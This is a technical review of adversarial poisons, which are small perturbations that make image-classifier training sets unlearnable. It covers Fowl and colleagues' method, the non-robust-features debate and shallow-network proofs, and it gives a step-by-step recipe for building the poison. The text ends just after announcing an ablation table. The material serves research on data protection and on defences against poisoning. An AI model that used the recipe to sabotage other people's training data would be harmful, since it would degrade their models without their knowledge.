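# Adversarial examples as training-set poisons: untargeted and class-targeted attacks

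## Poisoning a whole training set with small perturbations

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the examples a machine-learning model learns from. An availability poison is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all ordinary test data, not on one chosen input. Adversarial poisons are availability poisons for image classifiers. To make one, the poisoner alters each photograph in a labeled training set until an already trained network misclassifies it, keeping the changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. Every photograph keeps its true label. A new network trained on the altered set fits it almost perfectly but fails on ordinary photographs, often scoring worse than random guessing. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) named the method in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. The poisoner can push each image toward whichever error is easiest to cause, which makes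 the poison untargeted, or push all images of a class toward one wrong class chosen in advance, which makes it class-targeted.

### Classifiers, test sets and chance

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, θ. It takes an image x, a long list of brightness values, and returns a probability for each class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly that output fits the label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and has no upper limit for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts θ in many small steps, each of which lowers the average loss on a batch of training images. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images, none of them used in training, that the classifier labels correctly. A poison is stronger if it leads to lower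 clean accuracy.

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so random guessing scores 10 percent. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where chance is 0.1 percent. Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers, on the clean versions, and it reached 94.56 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.56 percent on ImageNet. A network that had learned nothing would score at chance, so one that scores well below chance must have learned something that leads it away from the right answer.

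### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this weakness to many small changes adding up. A linear classifier scores an image by multiplying each of its n brightness values by a weight and adding the products. If no value may change by more than ε, the most damaging perturbation changes every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 of the brightness range moves the score by about 96m. Random noise of the same size moves the score very little because its contributions mostly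 cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are linear enough for the same trick to work. Their one-step attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They also noted, following earlier work, that an example made against one model often fools others with different architectures or training data. A poisoner with no access to the victim's network depends on this transfer.

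Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a shorter stride and adds a correction. It nudges every brightness value in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back to the nearest allowed point if it has strayed too far from the original, and then starts again from there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With the current image written out in full, the update is

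$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the stride, 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the move back into the allowed region. The parameters θ stay fixed; only the image changes. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the same procedure lowers the loss. Since the loss is a complicated function of the image, PGD could in principle get stuck in poor spots. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

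The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the allowed region. Under the max-norm, no brightness value may change by more than ε. The usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) treats perturbations of this size as imperceptible, citing earlier work on adversarial examples. That seems slightly overstated, since Fowl and colleagues call 4/255 "almost imperceptible".

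A Euclidean budget limits the perturbation as a whole: the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 in many of its experiments. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that allows a change of about 2.3/255 to each, though the poisoner may concentrate it on fewer. A max-norm perturbation that uses its full 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so a result under one budget is weak evidence about the other. A Euclidean attack also follows the gradient divided by its own length instead of the signs of the gradient, a variant that appears in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

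Adversarial training uses the same machinery as a defense against attacks at test time. At each step the trainer computes fresh adversarial examples against the network as it currently stands, then updates the network on those examples with their true labels. The aim is a network that answers correctly everywhere in a small ball around each training image, or in symbols

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

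Training on an adversarial poison resembles adversarial training, since both use adversarial examples with true labels. But as Fowl and colleagues explain, the poisoned images never change. The poisoner computes them once, against another network, and the victim only has to fit one fixed point near each original image. Its training doesn't penalize wrong predictions elsewhere in the ball, including at the original image.

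### What the poisoner controls

In Fowl and colleagues' threat model, a poisoner may alter every training image within the perturbation budget but may not change any labels. The victim then trains a network from scratch on the altered data. The poisoner does not know the victim's architecture, random initial parameters or training recipe. The attack is more successful the further the victim's clean accuracy falls. This is a clean-label, black-box attack in the terminology of *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026). The paper distinguishes it from integrity attacks, which cause errors on particular test images without affecting overall validation accuracy.

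The poison is hard to clean up. Tao and colleagues point out that an expert who rechecks the labels will find them correct, and that a victim who could detect and discard the altered images would have no training set left. But the poisoner is at a disadvantage because they must act first. Huang and colleagues assume that the poisoner adds the noise once, before the data is released, and that nobody can revise it afterward, while the victim can try one training method after another.

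Fowl and colleagues tested what happens when only part of the training set is poisoned, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. They compared victim models trained on the clean part alone with victim models trained on both the clean and poisoned parts. The figures are clean accuracy in percent.

| Clean share of the training set | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poisoned rest | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poisoned rest |
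|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

On CIFAR-10, a model trained on 5,000 clean images reaches 82 percent accuracy, and adding 45,000 poisoned images raises that by three percentage points. With more clean data, adding the poisoned images lowers accuracy by at most one or two points. The poisoned images are therefore nearly worthless as training data, but they do little harm when the model also trains on enough clean images. Accuracy falls to chance or below only when the training set contains few or no clean images.

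### Sabotage and protection

Researchers give two different reasons for working on these poisons. One is the threat of sabotage. Tao and colleagues write from the potential victim's perspective. They note that companies scrape training data from strangers and public websites, and that practitioners in a survey of 28 organizations feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. They also mention accusations that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competitors' products, which the company denied.

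The other reason is to protect released data from unauthorized training. Huang and colleagues describe someone who wants to post a selfie that looks normal to friends but is useless to a company building a face-recognition model. Fowl and colleagues describe a social media company that perturbs its users' pictures before displaying them, partly to protect users' privacy and partly to keep a competitive advantage. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite pending lawsuits over scraped images and the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. They argue that owners need to protect their data before releasing it, since they can't do so afterward and legal remedies come only after misuse. In this part of the literature, the usual names are reversed, so the party adding the noise is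 the "protector" or "defender" and the party training the model is the "adversary".

The assumption that the poisoner controls the whole training set fits protection much better than sabotage. A saboteur who slips altered images into a large scraped collection will rarely reach all of it, and on the figures above, altering half of CIFAR-10 would have lowered the victim's accuracy by 0.28 points compared with deleting that half. A platform that perturbs every picture it serves controls everything it releases. Older, clean copies held by the scraper are still a problem, but the platform can then settle for a weaker success, in which the protected pictures add little to what the scraper already had. Fowl and colleagues judge their mixed-data results by that standard.

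### The two-level problem

Stated exactly, the poisoner's task contains the victim's training inside it:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta(\delta), x, y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

with every δᵢ inside the budget. The lower level, on the right, is the victim's: find the parameters that minimize the loss on the perturbed training images. The upper level, on the left, is the poisoner's: choose the perturbations so that those very parameters do as badly as possible on clean images drawn from the distribution 𝒟 behind the original data.

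For a simple learner such as a support vector machine, the poisoner can solve the lower-level problem exactly and work backward from the solution. With a deep network, the poisoner would have to trace a small change in a training image through the victim's entire training run to find out how it alters the final loss on clean data. A hundred passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images take about 39,000 parameter updates, and the poisoner would have to differentiate back through all of them to improve the perturbations once. Stopping the inner training after a few updates makes the calculation feasible, but Fowl and colleagues report that the inventors of this approximation found it ineffective against deep networks. And since the poisoner doesn't know the victim's architecture, even an exact solution would be exact only for the network the poisoner guessed.

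### From worm filters to deep networks

Attacks that harm a learner with correctly labeled data are older than deep learning. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, called an adversary of this kind "delusive". They attacked Polygraph, which generated signatures for computer worms from captured samples. One of its learners built the signature from byte strings that occurred in every sample of the worm. The attacker could therefore add strings the worm didn't need to early copies, wait for them to enter the signature, and leave them out of later copies, which then passed the filter. They calculated that a worm could reach 33 percent of vulnerable machines this way, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 percent.

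Deep networks proved harder to poison. *TensorClog* (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) aimed to make the gradients so small that the network stops improving during training. It reported a 272 percent increase in test error on CIFAR-10, but the starting error was low, so the absolute increase was smaller than that figure suggests. When Fowl and colleagues ran the method against a ResNet-18, the network still reached 84.24 percent accuracy.

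Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, did far more damage by approximating the two-level problem directly. They trained an auto-encoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs noise for it, against an imaginary victim. The procedure records the victim's path as it trains on the noisy images, then replays that path. At each recorded point, it adjusts the auto-encoder so that one more update on noisy data would leave the victim worse on clean data. With a max-norm limit of 0.032, almost exactly 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.28 to 28.77 percent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 99.32 to 0.25 percent, although with a much larger limit of 0.3. The poisoned networks had evidently fitted the noise, because when given the noise alone they still classified it correctly between 73 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. The same paper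 has a version in which the attacker chooses the wrong class for each true class. The attack is slow. Tao and colleagues timed it at 7,411.9 minutes on CIFAR-10, a little over five days, against 38.5 minutes for perturbations computed on an ordinary pretrained classifier.

In 2021 several groups published methods that were stronger or needed less computation. Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimizing noise, which makes the training images too easy to learn from. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) replaced the victim with a formula for the behavior of extremely wide networks, so the poisoner can skip the inner training run. Tao and colleagues tested five quick heuristics of their own, mainly to show that adversarial training defends against them. Fowl and colleagues' method was the simplest. They dropped the lower level of the problem, which models the victim's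 training, and ran PGD on the training images against a network already trained on clean data. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed 187 works on making data unlearnable and on removing it from models after training.

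## The earlier experiments on non-robust features

Two years before Fowl and colleagues published their poison, a group at MIT built almost the same training set for another purpose. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether an adversarial perturbation is a meaningless pattern that happens to fool one particular network, or contains something associated with the wrong class. This could be a texture common in ordinary photographs of deer but too faint for a person to notice. They trained new networks on sets of images whose labels matched the perturbation instead of the visible object, and these networks classified many ordinary photographs correctly. Restoring the true labels turns one of these training sets into a poison.

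### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. They give the definitions for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

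It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees on average after an adversary has changed every image in the worst allowed way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here 𝒮 is again the set of allowed perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the class on ordinary data, but small perturbations can destroy or reverse its correlation with the class. The outline of a ship would normally be robust, since disguising it takes large changes. A faint pattern spread over all 3,072 brightness values of a CIFAR-10 image may well be non-robust, because many tiny coordinated changes add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument.

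Ordinary training favors any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features because the perturbations keep reversing them. This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will often fool the other.

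### Two relabeled training sets

To build each set, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, on clean data. For each training image, they chose a target class, used PGD to lower the network's loss on that class, and saved the perturbed image with the target class as its new label. In the random-target set, they chose the target uniformly from all classes. In the fixed-target set, the target was the next class in the dataset's list, or the first class if the image belonged to the last, so cats were labeled "deer" and dogs were labeled "frog". They then trained a new network on each set in the ordinary way and tested it on clean photographs with their true labels.

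The perturbations had a maximum Euclidean norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on restricted ImageNet, and PGD took 100 steps of length 0.1. Restricted ImageNet merges 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine groups, such as birds and insects. The figures are clean accuracy in percent.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
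| Fixed target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equal in size. In restricted ImageNet, dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so the overall score may depend mostly on how well the network recognizes dogs.

The fixed-target result is lower but is much stronger evidence that the network learns from the perturbations. In the random-target set, the visible content of an image has no relation to its label, so even a weak signal in the perturbation is the best one available. In the fixed-target set, the visible content predicts the label perfectly, since everything that looks like a cat has the label "deer". A network that learned only this visible rule would fit the training set but misclassify every clean test image. The 43.7 percent accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which the network learned from even though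 the visible content fitted the labels just as well.

Ilyas and colleagues also shifted the test labels one class forward to measure how often the network followed the visible rule. Its predictions matched the shifted labels 16.2 percent of the time. They then rebuilt the training set with an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations should contain few non-robust features. With little to learn from the perturbations, a network trained on that version learned the visible rule, scoring 65.5 percent on the shifted labels and 5.8 percent on the true ones.

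Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a poison will work on an unknown victim. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that scored best on clean images.

### Putting the true labels back

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, noticed that moving every label in the fixed-target set back by one class turns the set into a class-targeted poison. The cat images that PGD pushed toward "deer", for example, go from the label "deer" back to "cat". Every image then has its true label, and the images of each class are adversarial examples aimed at one fixed wrong class.

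Training doesn't depend on what the classes are called, so a network trained on the renamed set should behave like the earlier one with its outputs renamed. The earlier network assigned clean images their true class y 43.7 percent of the time, so the poisoned network should assign them y − 1 equally often, labeling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

The victim classifies clean cats as birds, even though the poisoner pushed cats toward deer. This happens because the poisoner also used PGD to push the training images of birds toward "cat" and kept their label "bird". These images contain the non-robust features of cats, so the victim learns to associate those features with the label "bird".

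The same renaming gives the poison's expected strength, which Nakkiran did not state. The poisoned network is right whenever the earlier network would have predicted y + 1, which it did 16.2 percent of the time. Poisoning with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 should therefore cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3 percent to about 16 percent. Nakkiran's repetition of the fixed-target experiment, with ResNet-18 networks and only ten PGD steps, implies weaker poisons, which would leave 40.4 percent accuracy at a max-norm budget of 8/255 and 27.3 percent at a Euclidean budget of 2.5. All three poisoned accuracies are inferred from results on relabeled training sets. Fowl and colleagues later tested the link in the opposite direction by relabeling their own poisons.

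Renaming the classes cannot restore the true labels in the random-target set, because PGD pushed its cat images toward every class. Putting the true labels back creates a different learning problem, and the 63.3 percent figure does not show how much damage the relabeled set would do.

### The discussion in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the work, including Nakkiran's. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered them for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

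In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned the random-target result. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly, which is enough to make the feature predictive if the visible content is otherwise unrelated to the label. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target set using only the ten linear features of a robust linear model, and got 23.5 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since nonlinear robust features might account for more. The total accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3 percent, so the leakage is a larger part of the result than Goh suggests by comparing it with a total of 88 percent, which matches the restricted ImageNet figure.

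On the fixed-target set, the same procedure scored 6.81 percent, below chance, because the set's robust features point toward the wrong label and the perturbation is too small to reverse them. Engstrom and colleagues called the concern valid and said it had been one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target set. That set also leads to the class-targeted poison, so Goh's objection does not undermine the connection between these experiments and poisoning.

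Nakkiran's main objection was that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. To make them, Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks and had PGD minimize

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x,y)\right]$$

The first term pushes the attacked network f toward the target class. The second keeps the extra networks fᵢ predicting the true class, which should remove any pattern that networks trained on the same data have in common. The resulting images fooled f almost every time but almost never fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran then built a fixed-target training set from these images. The figures below are percentages for a max-norm budget of 8/255.

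| Adversarial examples | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training, true test labels | Accuracy after training, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's construction | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned little beyond the visible rule. By the renaming argument, the same images with their true labels would be a weak poison, because a victim network trained on them would still reach about 76 percent clean accuracy. An effective poison therefore needs perturbations that fool the surrogate and also contain patterns that other networks can learn.

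Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and said they had argued only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing overfitting and similar faults would not remove the problem. Nakkiran's examples did not transfer, and a new network learned nothing from them, which Engstrom and colleagues saw as support for their account.

Their reply also cited the result of 43.7 against 16.2 percent as a sign that networks tend to follow the non-robust rule rather than the visible one. That conclusion seems too general. With ordinary PGD at 8/255, Nakkiran's network followed the visible rule more often, by 40.4 to 23.7 percent. Under the Euclidean budget of 2.5, it followed the non-robust rule slightly more often, by 33.2 to 27.3 percent. The rule a network follows more often evidently depends on the attack and the training recipe.

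The definition of non-robust features also drew criticism. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. In a second comment, Goh showed that it also covers a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation. If mixtures were responsible, the attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the fixed-target set would fail on clean images. They agreed that a more precise definition was still needed, so the experiments are better supported than the formal theory.

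Eric Wallace proposed that the second network was simply being distilled from the first, with the labels and perturbations passing on what the first network had learned. The reply was that copying parameters can't explain the results, because the experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures. If distillation instead means that the second network learns the same features as the first, Wallace's proposal is the same as the original hypothesis.

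### Proofs for shallow networks

None of this explained how class information gets into a perturbation in the first place. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof, for a much simpler learner. Their network has one hidden layer and separates two classes. Only the hidden layer trains, for an unlimited time and in infinitely small steps. The training images must be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. Earlier work had shown that such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary, where the sign of the following sum decides the class of an input z:

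$$f^{\text{bdy}}(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle$$

The λₙ are positive weights. The most damaging perturbation of a given Euclidean length points along the gradient of this function, which is Σλₙyₙxₙ, a weighted sum of all the training images with their labels as signs. One perturbation thus contains a blend of the whole training set. If a second network trains on the perturbed images with new labels yₙᵃᵈᵛ, its boundary is

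$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda_n^{\text{adv}}y_n^{\text{adv}}\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda_n^{\text{adv}}}+\epsilon\,\frac{f^{\text{bdy}}(z)}{\left\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}$$

The first term comes from the visible images with their wrong labels. The second comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the original classifier's output. When the new labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. Kumano and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 99.99 percent, the second term then outweighs the first as the number of images and their dimension grow. The exceptions are inputs that strongly resemble a few training images without being weakly correlated with many others. The proof also assumes that these correlations don't cancel so much that their sums grow more slowly than the individual terms would suggest.

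This theorem covers the random-target experiment but not the stricter fixed-target one. With two classes, a fixed target flips every label, so the first term favors the wrong answer. If all images have length R and equal weight, the perturbations outweigh that term only when ε exceeds about R/√N, but the proof's orthogonality condition keeps ε below roughly 0.6R/√N. Within the theorem's range, a network trained on flipped labels would therefore learn from the images' visible features rather than the perturbations. To treat this case, Kumano and colleagues also assume that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features.

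The orthogonality condition is also too strict for real datasets. It requires the training images to be linearly independent, which is impossible for CIFAR-10 because it has 50,000 images with only 3,072 values each. A companion theorem proves agreement for practically any input when the perturbations are added to random noise instead of photographs. In experiments, deep networks trained on noise with Euclidean perturbations classified clean MNIST digits with 27.9 percent accuracy, but reached only 10.2 percent on CIFAR-10, which is chance level.

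Later that year the same three researchers removed the condition on the data. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, allow any data distribution, any budget and any training time, and use an ordinary one-step gradient attack. In exchange, the hidden layer must be so wide that its parameters barely move during training, a regime known as lazy training. For the simplest loss, they prove that the perturbation of image xₙ is parallel to

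$$\frac{T_f}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n$$

where T_f is the training time of the first network, Φ is a positive weight that is larger for similar images, and ξₙ is a remainder. The perturbation is again a blend of the training set, with more weight on images that resemble the one under attack. A second network trained on randomly labeled adversarial examples then agrees with the first on an input z under three conditions. Two simplified functions, one for each network, must both be far enough from zero at z, and they must have the same sign there. Higher-dimensional images always make this easier. Larger budgets, more images and longer training help only up to a point.

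The proofs are still far from covering deep networks. The width they require grows with the square of the input dimension. That square is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10, before other factors are included, although about 100 hidden neurons were enough in tests on high-dimensional Gaussian data. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow network's perturbations contain blends of raw images, whereas attacks on deep networks probably exploit higher-level patterns. The proofs establish that perturbations can contain enough class information to train a second network, which is the part of the account that matters most for poisoning, but they don't separate robust from non-robust features.

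### Tests and disputes since 2025

The relabeling experiments have held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated them on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 percent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. Kumano and colleagues, using a WideResNet and Euclidean perturbations, had reported 77.1 and 42.8 percent, respectively. Crawford and colleagues also confirmed Nakkiran's result. Training on examples that don't transfer gave 11.3 percent with random targets and 7.8 percent with fixed ones.

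They then asked how common such "adversarial bugs" are in ordinary attacks. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. They measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average output on an image, and divided that change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A score near zero means the perturbation affects only the attacked network. A score near one means the other networks also respond as if the class had changed. Among successful targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, 39.6 percent scored below 0.10 at a max-norm budget of 3/255, 14.5 percent at 5/255 and 0.2 percent at 8/255.

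These figures suggest that a poisoner using the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 will rarely produce pure bugs by accident, while one with a much smaller budget might waste part of it on them. Transfer between networks of the same architecture counts as evidence of a shared feature under this measure, so it can't show what the networks share.

Crawford and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations survive the random flips, crops, rotations and color changes common in training. At a perturbation size of 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples were still classified as their target class 95.1 percent of the time. Examples built not to transfer were still classified as their target class only 3.9 percent of the time, and mostly went back to being classified as their true class.

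Crawford and colleagues disagree more sharply with the original account about where features reside. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a partly robust network. In the later version, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 percent accuracy under attack at 8/255, but a network trained on the "robust" images made from it kept only 2.0 percent. Most of the successful attacks on the second network still changed features that it shared with its sister networks. Crawford and colleagues concluded that non-robust features had come back, because a feature depends on how a network processes an image as well as on the image itself. If so, a poisoner can't count on every victim extracting the same features from the same perturbed photographs.

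*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the non-robust features account to medical data. It also uses adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 to test how well networks generalize when they rely mainly on robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so their representations overlap and interfere. Such an explanation still has to account for the fixed-target result, in which a new network learned to recognize clean photographs from images whose visible content pointed to the wrong answer every time.

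## How the poison is made from a pretrained model

Fowl and colleagues make their poison by attacking an ordinary classifier on its own training images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network, the surrogate, on the clean training set. Fowl and colleagues use 40 passes over the data.
2. Freeze the surrogate's parameters, written θ*.
3. For each training image x, run PGD against the frozen surrogate to find a perturbation δ within the budget.
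4. Give the perturbed image x + δ the true label of the original.
5. Release the perturbed images and keep the originals private.

The surrogate never trains on a perturbed image.

### The two objectives

The untargeted version raises the surrogate's loss on the true label of each image:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

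The class-targeted version lowers the loss on a wrong label g(y), under the same limit:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i+\delta_i, g(y_i))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The function g is a permutation of the classes that leaves none in place, so each class is the target of exactly one other class. Fowl and colleagues number the classes and send class i to class i + 3, wrapping around at the end. On CIFAR-10 this pushes cats toward "frog", frogs toward "truck" and trucks toward "bird". The choice of targets affects the strength of the poison.

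Because θ* is fixed, each perturbation affects only its own term in the sum, so the poisoner can compute each one separately. The work is therefore easy to divide among machines, and a platform could perturb each new upload as it arrives without recomputing the perturbations on older images.

Both objectives make a network trained on clean images do badly on perturbed ones, whereas the poisoner wants a network trained on perturbed images to do badly on clean ones. Nothing guarantees that achieving the first achieves the second, so the case for the method is empirical. *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the work, compares the method with an approximation of the two-level problem. The approximation, adapted from an attack on single test images, chooses perturbations that align the victim's training gradients with an update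 that would harm the victim. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 36.83 percent, while PGD on a frozen surrogate reduced it to 6.25 percent.

### A worked example

A linear classifier with three classes and two input values can show how the objectives differ. Its weights are (1, 0) for dog, (0, 1) for cat and (−1, −1) for truck. The image is x = (0.6, 0.4), its label is "dog", and each step changes both values by 0.2.

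| Image | Dog score | Cat score | Truck score | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.0 | dog |
| After the untargeted step (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 | cat |
| After the step toward truck (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | dog |

The directions come from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The classifier exponentiates its scores and rescales them to sum to one, which gives probabilities of 0.49 for dog, 0.41 for cat and 0.10 for truck. For a linear classifier with weights wₖ and probabilities pₖ, the gradient of the loss on label y is

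$$\nabla_x L(x,y)=\sum_k p_k\,(w_k-w_y)$$

For "dog", the gradient is about (−0.61, 0.31). The untargeted attack raises the loss by moving each value in the direction of the gradient's sign, so it lowers the first value and raises the second. For "truck", the gradient is about (1.39, 1.31). The targeted attack lowers the loss on "truck" by moving each value against the gradient's sign, so it lowers both.

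The untargeted attack moves the image toward each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability. Here cat is the most probable wrong class, so the image moves toward it. Another dog image, at (0.6, −0.5), scores higher for truck than for cat, so the same attack would move it to (0.4, −0.7), closer to truck. Untargeted perturbations can therefore move images of one class toward several wrong classes, while the class-targeted attack moves every dog image toward the same one.

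A fixed target may be much harder to reach. The model classifies this image as a cat once the poisoner can change each value by more than 0.1, but as a truck only once the change exceeds about 0.53. With a budget of 0.2, the model still classifies the perturbed image as a dog, although the probability of "truck" rises from 10 to 17 percent. Photographs have far more values to adjust, so the usual budget can change the prediction much more. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) made a class-targeted poison for CIFAR-10 with 250 steps and a budget of 8/255. A separately trained ResNet-18 misclassified 95.55 percent of the poisoned images.

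### Steps, augmentation and cost

Fowl and colleagues run PGD for 250 steps on each image. They also use differentiable augmentation, a technique from work on poisons aimed at particular test images. Their public code, *adversarial poisons*, adapts the code of one such attack, *Witches' Brew*.

The technique prepares the perturbation for the victim's training routine. Most victims train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of their images, and these changes could spoil a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions. At each step t, the poisoner therefore applies a random flip and crop, Aₜ, to the perturbed image before passing it to the surrogate. In the class-targeted version the update is

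$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_\delta L(\theta^*, A_t(x+\delta^{t}), g(y))\right)\right)$$

"Differentiable" means that the poisoner can trace the gradient back through the flip and crop to the original pixels. Since Aₜ changes from step to step, the perturbation has to work across many altered copies of the image.

On CIFAR-10, 250 steps for each of 50,000 images come to 12.5 million forward and backward passes through the surrogate. Training the surrogate takes only 2 million, so most of the computation goes into the perturbations. Fowl and colleagues report about six hours on four GPUs. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) timed the class-targeted version at 40,140 seconds (a little over 11 hours), error-minimizing noise at 1,650 seconds, and their own method, which computes perturbations on a linear classifier,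 at 40.5 seconds.

### What the ablations show

An ablation changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. Fowl and colleagues' standard recipe uses a ResNet-18 surrogate, 250 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, differentiable augmentation and a budget of 8/255. The figures below are the clean accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10. The victim reaches 94.56 percent without poisoning.

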